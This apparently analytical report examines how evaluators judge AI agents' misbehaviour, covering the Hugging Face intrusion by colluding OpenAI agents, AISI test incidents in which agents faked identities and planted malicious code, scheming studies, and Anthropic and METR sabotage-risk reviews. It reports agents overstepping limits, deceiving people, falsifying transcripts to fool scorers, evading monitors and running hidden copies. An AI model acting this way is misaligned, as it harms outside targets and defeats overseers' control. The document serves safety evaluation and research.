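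AISI uses RepliBench to support arguments that a model can't replicate by itself, like the one METR's researchers made about GPT-4 in 2023. A model that can't do all the component tasks probably can't replicate by itself, but AISI doesn't claim that a model that passes them all could carry out the whole operation. The tests are becoming less useful for reassurance as success rates climb past 60%.

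The argument also applies only to the route to replication that AISI has in mind. A model that can't pass a cloud provider's identity checks may be able to steal computing power from someone who has passed them. The RepliBench results that AISI published for the five best-performing models date from the third quarter of 2025, before Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network. AISI had doubted real-world replication partly because models were weak at getting hold of machines. A model that can break into poorly defended networks may have a way around that weakness, though it would still have to keep the machines once their owners noticed.

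## Reporting what AI agents did in tests and in real incidents

In December 2025, AISI reported early signs of abilities linked to autonomy but no harmful or spontaneous behaviour in any model it had tested, according to Computer Weekly's *AI safeguards improving, says UK government-backed body*. By the end of July 2026, agents built on OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had broken into real companies and tried to trick real people, all during tests of their hacking ability. Evaluators then had to tell the public what the agents had done and why, which is harder than reporting a score because readers can disagree about whether the same recorded actions show deception or a misunderstood instruction.

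### From a transcript to a claim

The evidence is usually a transcript of an agent's actions, the results it got back and, if the developer shares it, the chain of thought. If the repair agent's transcript shows that it copied itself to a spare machine, deleted a log, and then told the engineer on duty that it had fixed the fault and changed nothing else, an evaluator can't call this deception yet.

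How to judge an agent's actions depends first on what it had been told. If another engineer had asked for a standby copy, the agent did its job but wrote a bad summary. In December 2026, AISI published results from a simulated company network that it had built to resist attack. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, took control of the network in every completed run. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reported that a misconfigured router gave the models an easier way in than AISI had intended. AISI had given the models only a goal, so using that route was fair, but it would have been misconduct if AISI had told them to leave the router alone.

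The agent's chain of thought may show why it deleted the log. But incriminating reasoning is stronger evidence than innocent reasoning, because a model can omit its real reasons from what it writes.

The evaluator also needs to know how often the behaviour happened, and out of how many opportunities. After Claude models got into outside organisations' systems during hacking tests, Anthropic searched a large set of transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the search flagged. Claude found the four incidents that Anthropic already knew about and nothing else as severe. That is reassuring, but dividing four by 9.2 million would give a misleadingly low rate, because few of the agents in those transcripts can have been in the same position. In all four incidents, Anthropic's testing partner had connected Claude to the open internet by mistake, and Claude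 had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, so the incidents are poor evidence that Claude would knowingly attack a real company.

An evaluator can justify the word "deceived" without deciding whether a model has a mind. The evaluator only needs to show that the agent had the correct information, told someone something else, and got closer to its goal by doing so. "Wanted" can mean that whenever one method failed, the agent tried another way to get the same result. Experiments can test such claims. If the repair agent stops deleting logs when no monitor reads them, it was probably deleting them because of the monitor.

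### Lessons from ape language

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), by Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at AISI, argued that research on AI scheming risked repeating the mistakes of ape language research in the 1970s. Several research groups in that decade taught signs to apes and reported that the animals were learning language. One of the researchers, Herbert Terrace, later studied video of his own chimpanzee, Nim, and concluded that Nim had mostly been copying his teachers.

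They complain that the research relies too much on anecdote. Striking transcripts get retold, but readers hear little about the runs in which nothing happened. They also complain that many experiments lack a control condition. If a model disables a monitor after reading that the monitor will interfere with its goal, researchers should check what the model does when the monitor is harmless, or when the model has no goal. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model was protecting its goal or would have disabled the monitor anyway.

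Summerfield and colleagues also object that researchers attribute human traits to models too readily, and that the field has no strong theory of what scheming is. Without such a theory, almost any unwanted behaviour can count as evidence of scheming. They recommend ways to study scheming more rigorously, and don't argue that it is impossible.

That September, Apollo Research and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), which avoids some of these problems. The researchers couldn't observe a hidden aim directly, so they counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. In one scenario, a model had to answer chemistry questions after coming across a document that said a model would not be deployed if it did too well in chemistry.

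Researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to reason about written principles against covert action before acting. They then tested the models in more than 180 environments, grouped into 26 evaluations, that were very different from those used in training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3, and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini. The researchers had designed the environments to tempt the models, so the 13% doesn't show how often o3 misbehaved for ordinary users. The fall is more informative, since the models faced the same tests before and after training.

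The researchers also tried the method on a model they had trained to pursue a hidden goal. The model largely stopped pursuing the goal, but they could still get it to misbehave when they tested it harder.

The main difficulty with the result is that the models often wrote that they were probably being tested for alignment. To check whether this affected their behavior, the researchers changed the models' reasoning so that they continued with or without the thought that they were in a test. The models acted covertly less often with that thought than without it, so the researchers couldn't rule out that awareness of being tested explained part of the improvement.

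If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the measured rate of covert action could be far below the rate in real use. Suppose a trained model never acts covertly when it suspects a test, but does so 4% of the time when it thinks the situation is real. If it suspects a test nine times out of ten, researchers will measure a rate of 0.4%. In real use that looks nothing like a test, the rate would be 4%, ten times higher. These numbers are invented, but the published result doesn't rule out a similar gap.

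The study addresses the complaints about anecdote and missing controls fairly well, because it covers many environments, compares the same models before and after a change, and manipulates the suspected cause. It does less to address the complaint about theory. A model that secretly breaks one rule to finish a task counts as acting covertly, and so would one with a long-term plan against its developer, but most people would call only the second scheming. The researchers acknowledged that covert actions were a proxy for scheming.

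Defenders of anecdotes can reasonably reply that a single well-documented case is enough to show that something can happen, and that accident investigators don't wait for a controlled trial before reporting on a plane crash. The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that describing a system in terms of beliefs and desires is legitimate when this predicts what it will do. For example, "the agent believes that a scorer will read its transcript" is useful if the agent starts altering its transcript and would stop if it learned that nobody reads it. The criticism from Summerfield and colleagues is strongest when a report gives a few alarming cases without saying how many runs produced them.

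### What investigators found in the Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a particular flaw to break a program. OpenAI meant to isolate the agents from each other, but *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 of them had discovered a way to exchange messages. These agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face. Earlier accounts had involved only one or two agents, according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026).

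Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR, and Ryan Greenblatt is Redwood Research's chief scientist. METR's copy of the report by Wijk and colleagues describes Greenblatt as contracting with METR. Redwood therefore contributed an experienced investigator to a joint team, so its name on the report shouldn't count as separate confirmation.

OpenAI clearly told each agent to use only the intended flaw and that it would fail if it used another approach. But the benchmark's creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the programs can't be broken in the intended way. The agents that found each other usually had one of these impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

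The agents worked out the answers within hours. But they had read the paper describing the benchmark, and they believed an automated scorer would go through their transcripts and reject any answer obtained the wrong way. OpenAI wasn't using such a scorer, so the agents could apparently have got full marks by submitting the answers they already had. Instead, they spent the following days trying to defeat the nonexistent scorer, and broke into Hugging Face partly hoping to learn how it worked.

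Wijk and colleagues had AI models read the transcripts of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour and label the reasons each agent gave. An agent could receive several labels.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to the task, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
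| Exploring an opportunity | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program under attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents or the group | 21 |

The investigators didn't have time to check these labels closely. The first figure would still roughly hold if quite a few labels were wrong, but the last one might not. Helping other agents was clearly a motive in some cases, because agents took risks that could only benefit the rest. Some deliberately ran experiments that were likely to ruin their own chance of passing, so that the others could learn from the result. One such agent wrote that its prospects were "maybe already near zero" and that sacrificing itself was rational.

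In a smaller set of transcripts that the investigators scanned for this, agents often acknowledged that the attack was outside the task. One gave its reasons for continuing as "task impossible, peers doing it". Agents occasionally acted on ethical doubts. One refused to take part, and another blocked a plan to email a researcher for access to data, objecting that this would manipulate a real person. But of 533 agents active on the message board as the attack grew, more than 90% quickly joined the attack.

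None of the agents warned a human, and the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered it. Some agents thought reporting wasn't their job, some saw no easy way to do it, and others took their concerns to the group instead. This is worrying for any company that hopes its AI agents will report each other, although OpenAI's agents might have behaved differently if given a clear way to contact someone.

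The investigators found more evidence of agents trying to deceive automated systems than people. At least a fifth of the agents showed clear interest in tampering with their own transcripts, and about 7% of the transcripts contained false records of what an agent had done. The false records that the investigators found were small, obvious tests of the technique. Whenever the agents explained the tampering, they said it was to fool the automated scorer. They also often reasoned about getting past automated security checks at OpenAI and Hugging Face. Reasoning about hiding from people was rare and weak, though the investigators warned that their scans could have missed stronger examples.

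The agents put a lot of effort into falsifying the record of their actions but seemed uninterested in altering their written chain of thought, which often described the cheating openly. This makes the chain of thought more believable, because an agent trying to hide its motives from human investigators would have had good reason to alter it first.

### The limits of six days

OpenAI gave the investigators a first batch of about 285 transcripts, which it had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. Transcripts selected this way can show how agents attacked but not how many declined. On their last visit, the investigators received 1,196 transcripts, chosen by searching for any contact with the main message board. They then tried to trace 100 randomly chosen messages to their senders, and estimated from the results that the agents in their collection accounted for well over 95% of the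 activity on the board.

Even with good data, the rate of misbehaviour in this incident depends on which agents are counted. More than 90% of the agents on the message board as the attack took off joined the attack, as did somewhat under 60% of all those that used the board during the period. The 700 attackers were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched. That low figure may understate the agents' tendency to misbehave, because most of the others never found the board. The 90% figure overstates the tendency of a typical agent, since most of those on the board had got there by looking for a way to cheat.

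The investigators used about $400,000 in API credits from OpenAI to have GPT-5.6 Sol agents read the transcripts. About 5% of the agents in the incident were also GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues found that the model tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about, which could make the agents' motives seem more innocent and their teamwork more impressive. They saw no sign that it had lied to them, but weren't confident that they would have noticed.

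The other 95% were a research model that OpenAI never intended to release. The investigators couldn't run it, and OpenAI removed some information from the report about how it had trained and used the model. That information could matter because an OpenAI researcher told the investigators that agents had been trained to cooperate with other agents in certain cases. If so, the agents' apparent loyalty to the group may partly be trained cooperation that carried over to a situation where OpenAI didn't want it. The agreed scope didn't cover how the behaviour arose, whether it was part of a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse. METR wants independent investigations to cover all of this and, according to The Decoder, thinks a full one could take weeks or months.

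OpenAI published its own account on the same day. According to Insurance Journal's *OpenAI Report Says Its Network Was Hacked* (2026), that account also covers agents that broke into OpenAI's systems, tried to conceal their behaviour or cheated on tasks unrelated to hacking. Wijk and colleagues didn't investigate the earlier incidents in training or the continued break-in at OpenAI after 13 July. They hadn't seen OpenAI's report before it came out and didn't check its claims.

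The two accounts agree that an unreleased research model was mainly responsible, but differ more in how they describe what went wrong. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) called the models' actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". METR and Redwood explain more specifically that the agents were trying very hard to get a passing score, and that many had a task no honest agent could pass. Their explanation is somewhat more uncomfortable for a developer. OpenAI's description fits the purpose of the exercise, which was to measure hacking skill, but an agent rewarded in training for passing may well be pursuing the score instead.

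Agreement between the reports is also weaker confirmation than it appears. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* acknowledges that METR and Redwood's work informed its analysis, and METR and Redwood relied on OpenAI's data and explanations. If OpenAI had failed to record something important, METR and Redwood might not have found out.

### AISI's 122 runs

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an incident during AISI's own testing, two weeks after the attack on Hugging Face. AISI was testing seven models on two simulated networks when, on 28 July, its security team noticed unusual data leaving a test system. AISI stopped the runs and isolated the machines within an hour. It later counted 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the 122 runs.

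In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people and used them to press the maintainer to accept the code. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier posts to look harmless. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm. Agents also sent harmful files to real people and left accounts and instructions for other agents, and some of those agents found and used them.

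Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 unsanctioned actions, in nine of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models had no recorded cases in a combined 44 runs.

The number of actions doesn't show that Mythos 5 is seven times as likely to misbehave, because the actions weren't all independent. AISI says that most of them came from one agent's sustained effort. Later agents could also pick up what earlier ones had left on the internet, so one bad run could lead to another.

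The instructions were less clear than those in the ExploitGym runs. According to OpenAI, the prompt named the simulated networks the agents could attack and several systems they could not. But AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. It hadn't told them what else they could use it for, or told them not to manipulate people. In a number of runs, AISI had set up the prompt wrongly, so that the agent thought the task had no solution within the rules. An impossible task seems to have played a part here, as it did at OpenAI, but it can't be the whole explanation, because in some runs the agent had everything it needed and still went out of bounds.

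In a passage quoted by Willison, a software developer who blogs about AI, AISI says it is uncertain to what extent the agent recognised that it was acting against real people. The main report says that the evidence so far is mixed. The maintainer would have received the same messages whether or not the agent knew he was real, but an agent that took him for part of an elaborate game would be showing poor judgement about its situation, while one that knew he was a person would be showing something closer to indifference to him.

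A year after its researchers had warned about attributing human traits to AI, AISI wrote that the agent was never told to deceive and that "deception emerged as a by-product of pursuing the task". The agent created false identities, used them to persuade someone, and covered its tracks when challenged, so the word "deception" seems justified for what it did. But a person who does this knows there is somebody to deceive, and AISI hadn't established that the agent did. Elsewhere in the report AISI used the more careful phrase "potentially deceptive", which Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* kept. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, avoids the problem by calling such conduct "genie behavior", which suggests a wish granted in a way the wisher never intended.

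AISI said it intended to work with METR on an independent review. On 23 October it published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had attempted the attack. By then it had turned the incident into a test for other models.

### Two opposite results for GPT-6 Astra

Punto Informatico's *GPT-6 Astra può eseguire attacchi supply chain* reports that AISI tested GPT-6 Astra before OpenAI released it in September 2026. AISI put the model in a simulated environment, gave it a summary of earlier failed attempts at the task, and checked whether it would attack software outside the test. GPT-6 Astra completed a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that others rely on, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0% for GPT-5.5.

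Astra often asked for permission first, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even when it had noted in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) reported that AISI then rewrote the instructions to limit the scope to the listed local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated targets on the internet. Unclear instructions therefore can't explain all the attacks, although the word "occasionally" suggests that they explain many.

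The 29.2% reflects both Astra's willingness to attack and its ability to finish an attack, so the figures don't show that Astra is almost five times as willing to attack. For example, two models that each start an attack in half of their runs would have rates of 30% and 6% if one finished 60% of its attacks and the other finished 12%. Ability probably doesn't explain the whole difference, because AISI found that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activity in general, including fake identities and misleading comments, more often than the older models.

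By contrast, OpenAI reported in Astra's system card that the model was better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and better at staying within its authorised scope. In simulations of more than 54,000 of OpenAI's own coding tasks, Astra was flagged for more serious misbehaviour about half as often as Sol. OpenAI also built a test based on the Hugging Face incident to see whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its assigned target. noze's *GPT-6 Astra* gives the results as 48.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol without its production safeguards and 0.0% for Astra.

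Both sets of results can be right, because OpenAI and AISI looked for different kinds of failure. OpenAI based its test on its own incident, and AISI based its simulation on its own. A developer that has just had a serious incident will work hardest on preventing that one, so its next model may improve much more there than elsewhere. Even a score of zero doesn't prove that a model never misbehaves, since one that misbehaves in 1% of runs has about a 5% chance of completing 300 runs without a failure. AISI acknowledged that its method has a similar weakness, because tests based on past incidents can't find failures that no earlier model has shown.

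A company that publishes only the favourable result can give readers the wrong impression. In *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing*, Socket complained that OpenAI's launch announcement used the 0% figure and left out the independent findings, although the longer system card described them. Socket has a commercial interest because it sells protection against supply chain attacks, but anyone can check its complaint.

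### What switched-off safeguards and simulations do to a rate

AISI turned off the developers' cyber classifiers, filters that detect and block hacking, in its July runs and its test of Astra. OpenAI also turned them off for GPT-5.6 Sol in the ExploitGym runs. Testing without the filters gives a better measure of the model itself but is less representative of what its customers will experience. OpenAI's standard safeguards are supposed to block what Astra did, so the 29.2% figure is a poor guide to how often the public version would complete such an attack.

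The figure is more relevant inside AI companies, where staff have legitimate reasons to run models without the usual filters. Every incident described here happened in such a setting. To estimate the danger there, an evaluator needs to know how often staff turn the filters off, what the agents can reach when the filters are off, and whether anyone is monitoring them. AISI admitted that in July it had no monitoring designed to watch the evaluation as it ran.

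Simulations are harder to interpret because they can bias a rate in either direction. Apollo Research and OpenAI found that models behaved better when they thought someone was testing their alignment. If Astra recognised AISI's simulation as that kind of test, the true rate could be higher than 29.2%. But the true rate could be lower if Astra concluded that the environment was artificial and nobody could get hurt. AISI called simulation awareness the main limitation of its results, but still thought Astra might attempt such behaviour outside a simulation, partly because of the earlier incidents.

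The incidents are useful evidence because the targets were real, whatever the agents believed. Mythos 5 contacted strangers, and OpenAI's agents took data from Hugging Face. But evaluators can't use the incidents to estimate reliably how often such behaviour occurs, since they happened under unusual conditions and investigators looked at them because something had gone wrong. Evaluators can run simulations repeatedly under conditions they choose, but the agent may not take the situation seriously. They need both, and should be most confident about behaviour that appears in both.

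### Overreach and the pursuit of power

These agents broke rules, stole credentials, misled people and cooperated against their operators' wishes, all of which would be useful in a takeover. As far as investigators could tell, though, the agents did these things to finish their assigned tasks, or at least to appear to have finished them, rather than to attempt a takeover. AISI says this explicitly about its own incident.

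An agent seeking lasting power would probably behave differently in ways evaluators can look for. It would collect access its task didn't require and keep it for later, try to avoid being shut down, hide from the people who could stop it, and carry on after finishing the task.

The Hugging Face agents fit this description only in part. Of the 100 agents whose motives the investigators labelled, two thirds had some interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and some wrote of building up general abilities for the group. That is the closest thing to power-seeking in the investigators' report. But the agent that coordinated much of the earlier cheating lost interest in Hugging Face once the others found no link to the programs they were trying to break. When Hugging Face shut the agents out, the ones whose reasoning the investigators quote mostly waited, or told the others that a password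 had stopped working.

Some agents accepted that an experiment would end their run for good, which also counts against a drive for power. But an agent's aims can outlast its run. Agents passed on their notes before they ran out of time, and others picked up the work. A later group found the message board again after the period that METR and Redwood studied. An evaluator who looked only for agents resisting their own shutdown would miss that agents can continue each other's work.

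The incidents do raise the estimated risk of takeover, but indirectly. They show that hundreds of agents can organise themselves around an aim that their developer didn't choose, that knowing an action is wrong seldom stops them, and that they may not tell anyone what they are doing. A future agent might have a longer, more open-ended task, such as keeping a company ahead of its rivals. More computing power and less human interference would help with almost any version of that task, so the agent could seek power for the same reason that OpenAI's agents sought information about the scorer. This is an argument about what might happen with other tasks, and nobody has observed such power-seeking in these transcripts.

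The most informative evidence would be what the agents did after they succeeded. At OpenAI, many agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment early on 12 July, probably because something outside the experiment shut them down. METR and Redwood think most of them hadn't yet submitted their answers, so the investigators couldn't see whether the agents would have left Hugging Face alone once they had a passing score.

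## Judging whether AI agents could go rogue inside the companies that build them

Most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, so an evaluator who tested only finished products would have missed it. Developers also put the models they do release to work internally first. In a reply that thezvi reprinted in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic had Mythos-class models in February 2026 but didn't make them generally available until June. In August, Anthropic disclosed an internal model, "Model 2", that it has no plans to ship, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

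Agents inside an AI company can also do more damage than a customer's agents. A customer's agent usually has the customer's passwords and works on the customer's files. The company's own agents may be able to edit the code that trains the next model, or the software that monitors other agents. In its August *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic treats a catastrophe from outside use of a misaligned model as less likely than one from internal use. Staff also can't watch everything the agents do. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reported testimony by METR's president, Chris Painter, that agents work so fast and in such volume that detailed human supervision is often impossible. Companies therefore use AI systems to monitor other AI systems.

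Testing a model at its release still makes sense for some dangers. For example, a model that could help someone make a pathogen becomes much more dangerous when millions of people can use it. But if a model might work against its developer, it can start as soon as the developer first uses it, even before release.

### Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage

Anthropic published a long argument about this danger in October 2025. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) presented the argument as practice for obligations that the company's scaling policy might later impose. The argument covers Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 as they stood in summer 2025. The work took six months and drew on information from hundreds of people, according to a summary of a talk by Bowman (2025), *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*. Anthropic (2025) concluded that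 there was a "very low, but not completely negligible" risk of the models acting on their own in ways that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe.

The word "later" makes this category broad, because it includes sabotage that might itself do little visible harm. Anthropic considered nine pathways. A model could do poor work across safety research in general, or spoil one important project. It could hide flaws in code for future models to exploit, or poison their training data. It could leak information to damage its developer, copy itself out of the company and operate independently, or keep a rogue deployment running on the company's own machines. Outside Anthropic, it could sabotage research at another AI developer or distort decisions in a major government.

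Anthropic also made three claims that counted against all nine pathways:

- Opus 4 was unreliable at very complex tasks, especially those that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work.
- On complex tasks, it could not reliably hide its reasoning or cover its tracks, even when someone told it to.
- It was unlikely to have dangerous goals that stayed the same from one interaction to the next.

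These claims partly back each other up. Even if Opus 4 had a stable dangerous goal, it would still have to carry out a long plan and conceal it.

For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied its unredacted draft, a draft review by its own stress-testing team, and sample data from its alignment tests. It also let METR ask Apollo Research about an early version of Opus 4. METR wanted to check Anthropic's written answers by interviewing employees who hadn't seen them, which is a good way to catch a misleading answer. It had interviewed only one employee by the time it published, and that employee's account was broadly consistent with the answers.

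METR's questions led Anthropic to correct one mistake. Anthropic first told METR that its training had put negligible pressure on the models' chain of thought. When METR asked for details, Anthropic investigated further, found evidence that the pressure might not have been negligible, and revised parts of its report. The correction matters because a developer that penalises a model for writing down bad intentions may teach it to hide those intentions rather than drop them. Monitors that read the chain of thought would then miss them. The mistake also shows that a company can unintentionally give an evaluator a wrong answer.

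### What METR accepted and what it disputed

METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk was low, and with its judgement on each of the nine pathways. It fully accepted the claim about unreliability but only "mostly" accepted those about hiding and goals. An earlier version of its review listed six significant issues. The published version lists three, and METR thought none of them affected the main conclusion.

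One concerned the assumption that a model with bad motives would have to reason about them in writing. METR thought that Opus 4 could in theory do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests wouldn't reveal. If training had often rewarded the repair agent for removing records of its failed attempts, it might delete a log automatically, without writing a plan in its chain of thought that a monitor could find.

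METR also thought Anthropic was too sure its alignment tests had measured Opus 4's normal behaviour. Recognising a test could be fairly simple, so training might have taught the model to do it without any written reasoning.

The remaining significant issue was that Anthropic hadn't explained how it decided which acts of sabotage were too complex for the model. Running a secret operation for weeks is clearly hard, but spoiling a safety experiment or slipping bad examples into training data might be easy if nobody checks. METR pointed out that existing models could conceivably carry out such sabotage if a company took no precautions.

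One minor issue was Anthropic's argument that its model wasn't learning to conceal cheating. Anthropic had trained against the cheating it caught, and observed that visible cheating in the model's code and mentions of cheating in its reasoning fell at the same rate. It argued that if the model were learning concealment, the mentions would have fallen faster. METR was unconvinced because both counts would also fall if the model were getting better at hiding cheating in both places. METR was also unconvinced by trials in which auditors had found the faults in models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. Those faults were broad, common and easy to trigger, so the trials didn't show whether Anthropic would notice something rare or subtle.

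Despite these serious objections, METR could still agree, mainly because Opus 4 was weak and experience with earlier models gave little reason to expect a hidden problem. METR thought an elaborate and expensive set-up might get the model to do hour-long software tasks reliably, but that even this would probably be far below the ability needed for a real sabotage risk. This argument was reasonable for Opus 4, but it meant that METR's doubts about hidden motives would matter more with each stronger model. METR recommended that Anthropic find ways to put upper bounds on the abilities of models that can do tasks lasting tens or hundreds of hours.

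### From "very low" to "low"

In early 2026, Anthropic made the same overall claim about the much stronger Claude Opus 4.6, that the risk was "very low but not negligible". NDTV's *Anthropic's Sabotage Report Flags Cases Of Chemical Weapon Development, Deception* quoted the company as saying that the model had, in rare instances, sent unauthorised emails to complete tasks, and that it had aggressively acquired authentication tokens (digital passes to other systems) during internal pilot use.

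METR again agreed with the overall rating in March, but its doubts about the alignment tests had become its main disagreement. It thought evaluation awareness might have weakened the results. It also knew of some misaligned behaviour, all of low severity, that the tests had missed, which suggested there might be more. METR thought several of Anthropic's supporting claims were weak without further analysis and experiments.

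METR acknowledged that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already been using Opus 4.6 for weeks without major incidents. This is useful evidence against frequent or clumsy misbehaviour, but much weaker evidence against sabotage, which is by definition covert and may do its damage later. No such evidence exists for the models that matter most here, which have never been released outside the company.

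In August, Anthropic raised its own rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from very low to low, according to The Next Web. It isn't clear how big a change this is. METR's 2025 review used both "low" and "very low" for the same two models, without giving a probability for either.

In 2025, Anthropic claimed that Opus 4 could not reliably cover its tracks on complex tasks. In August 2026, it claimed only that its models were "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and it listed the possibility that they had stronger ones among the limitations. Anthropic thought it very unlikely that a model had a severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody knew about, but if one did, it thought safeguards were only "somewhat likely" to mitigate the catastrophic harm. Much of its case for safety therefore rests on evidence that the models aren't misaligned, and METR had criticised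 that kind of evidence in both of its earlier reviews.

In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They called their review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions. thezvi summarised the review as questioning the methodology while affirming that the risk was low.

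### METR's scale for the four companies

In these reviews, METR criticised a case that Anthropic had made, so it could not compare the company with its rivals. In February and March 2026, METR gathered its own evidence on the agents of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and in May it published a joint verdict.

METR described the danger by the kind of rogue deployment the agents could manage. The scale starts with a minimal deployment, which needs only a few agents running without human knowledge or permission. The repair agent would qualify if it started a copy of itself on a spare machine over a weekend without anyone knowing. A much more dangerous deployment would be large and stay hidden while the company actively investigated. At the top of the scale, agents would keep running even when the company knew about them and made removing them a high priority.

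METR uses "robustness" to mean how well a group of rogue agents can resist removal. This is different from staying hidden, since a company might know exactly where the agents are running and still fail to get rid of them. Robustness also depends on how hard the company tries. An engineer who closes one suspicious program might leave other copies running, but a company that treats the problem as an emergency can cancel every password and switch off whole clusters of machines.

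This scale measures closeness to takeover more directly than the time horizon does. Judging danger from a 16-hour horizon takes a long chain of assumptions, while an agent that can survive a determined shutdown has obviously removed one of the main protections against takeover. But the scale has no numbers, and the gaps between its levels may be very uneven. The result also depends as much on the company's defences as on its models. Agents that might be harmless at a company with good monitoring could be hard to remove at one that doesn't know what is running on its servers.

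### Ability, motive and safeguards

METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not keep a large one hidden from an active investigation or running through a high-priority effort to shut it down. That puts them near the bottom of this scale.

METR assessed the agents' abilities by running six benchmarks, four of them its own, and asking the companies how they used agents internally. It also set eight open-ended challenges, ranging from hacking METR's infrastructure to working out how to mimic sunlight. Agents were already doing significant engineering work at the companies. They did best on tasks where progress was easy to check, and much worse at strategy and stealth.

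This uneven ability explains most of the difference between the two conclusions. Starting a copy is ordinary engineering, and the agent finds out within seconds whether it has worked. Hiding the copy is harder to practise and to check. An agent that alters a log isn't told if an investigator notices the gap, and it may only learn of its mistake when someone shuts it down.

METR's evidence on motive came mostly from real behaviour. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reported that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. The incidents came from published documents, private reports by the companies, and agents cheating in METR's own tests. METR rated each one on overreach (how far the agent knowingly exceeded the user's intentions) and deceptiveness (what it did to avoid detection).

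Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes a case in which OpenAI told an internal agent to use particular software. The agent did the task another way and inserted code to erase the evidence. This would score fairly high for deceptiveness, though the overreach seems modest. An agent that openly broke out of its test environment would show more overreach and less deception. Scoring the two separately is sensible because a company can usually stop an agent that overreaches openly.

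METR gave little weight to standard tests of propensity or to staged demonstrations of misalignment. Agents may behave differently when they recognise a test, as METR had noted in an earlier progress report. Real incidents mostly avoid that problem, but the 44 cases can't show how common misaligned behaviour is. They also can't show which company's agents are worst, because companies with better monitoring will find more incidents.

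METR found that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overreached in order to finish the task or appear to finish it. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no agent that had done anything egregious to gain long-term power. The "motive" in METR's conclusion could therefore be as ordinary as wanting to finish a task. An agent might start an unauthorised copy on a second machine because the first is too slow to finish the job by morning, even if it has no desire for freedom.

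METR found that real monitoring systems had caught many instances of harmful behaviour, but that their quality varied and that agents could disable or fool some of them. Based on an exercise in which one of its researchers played the part of a model inside Anthropic, METR concluded that doing this would be very hard for current models.

The chain of thought was the main reason for optimism. METR concluded from information about the models' design that each company's most capable model could not carry out a long series of reasoning steps without writing them down. METR also tested models without written reasoning on four benchmarks. If METR's conclusion is right, monitoring should work best against the most dangerous deployments, since an agent would need a lot of planning to stay hidden for months. It would work less well against a minimal deployment, because an agent may need hardly any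 reasoning to start one. METR had made a similar point about Opus 4's "instinctual" reasoning the year before.

METR also relied on the companies' statements that they had not intentionally trained the reasoning to look legible. Anthropic's mistaken first answer in 2025 is a good reason to be careful with such statements. A company might have affected the chain of thought by accident without its staff knowing.

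### From one unauthorised copy to a takeover

Suppose the repair agent has started its copy on a spare machine. Each day, there is a 3% chance someone finds it during ordinary work, perhaps because an engineer needs the machine or an accountant questions the electricity bill. The copy then has about an 81% chance of lasting a week but only about 6% of lasting three months.

If the company starts looking and has a 50% chance of finding the copy each day, the copy has less than a 1% chance of staying hidden for a week. Making more copies also makes hiding harder. If a hundred copies ran on separate machines, each with the original 3% chance of discovery, there would be only about a 5% chance that nobody found any of them on the first day. The agents' true odds could be better, because real copies might share one badly monitored cluster, where staff would probably find all of them or none. But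 an operation large enough to be useful generally leaves more traces.

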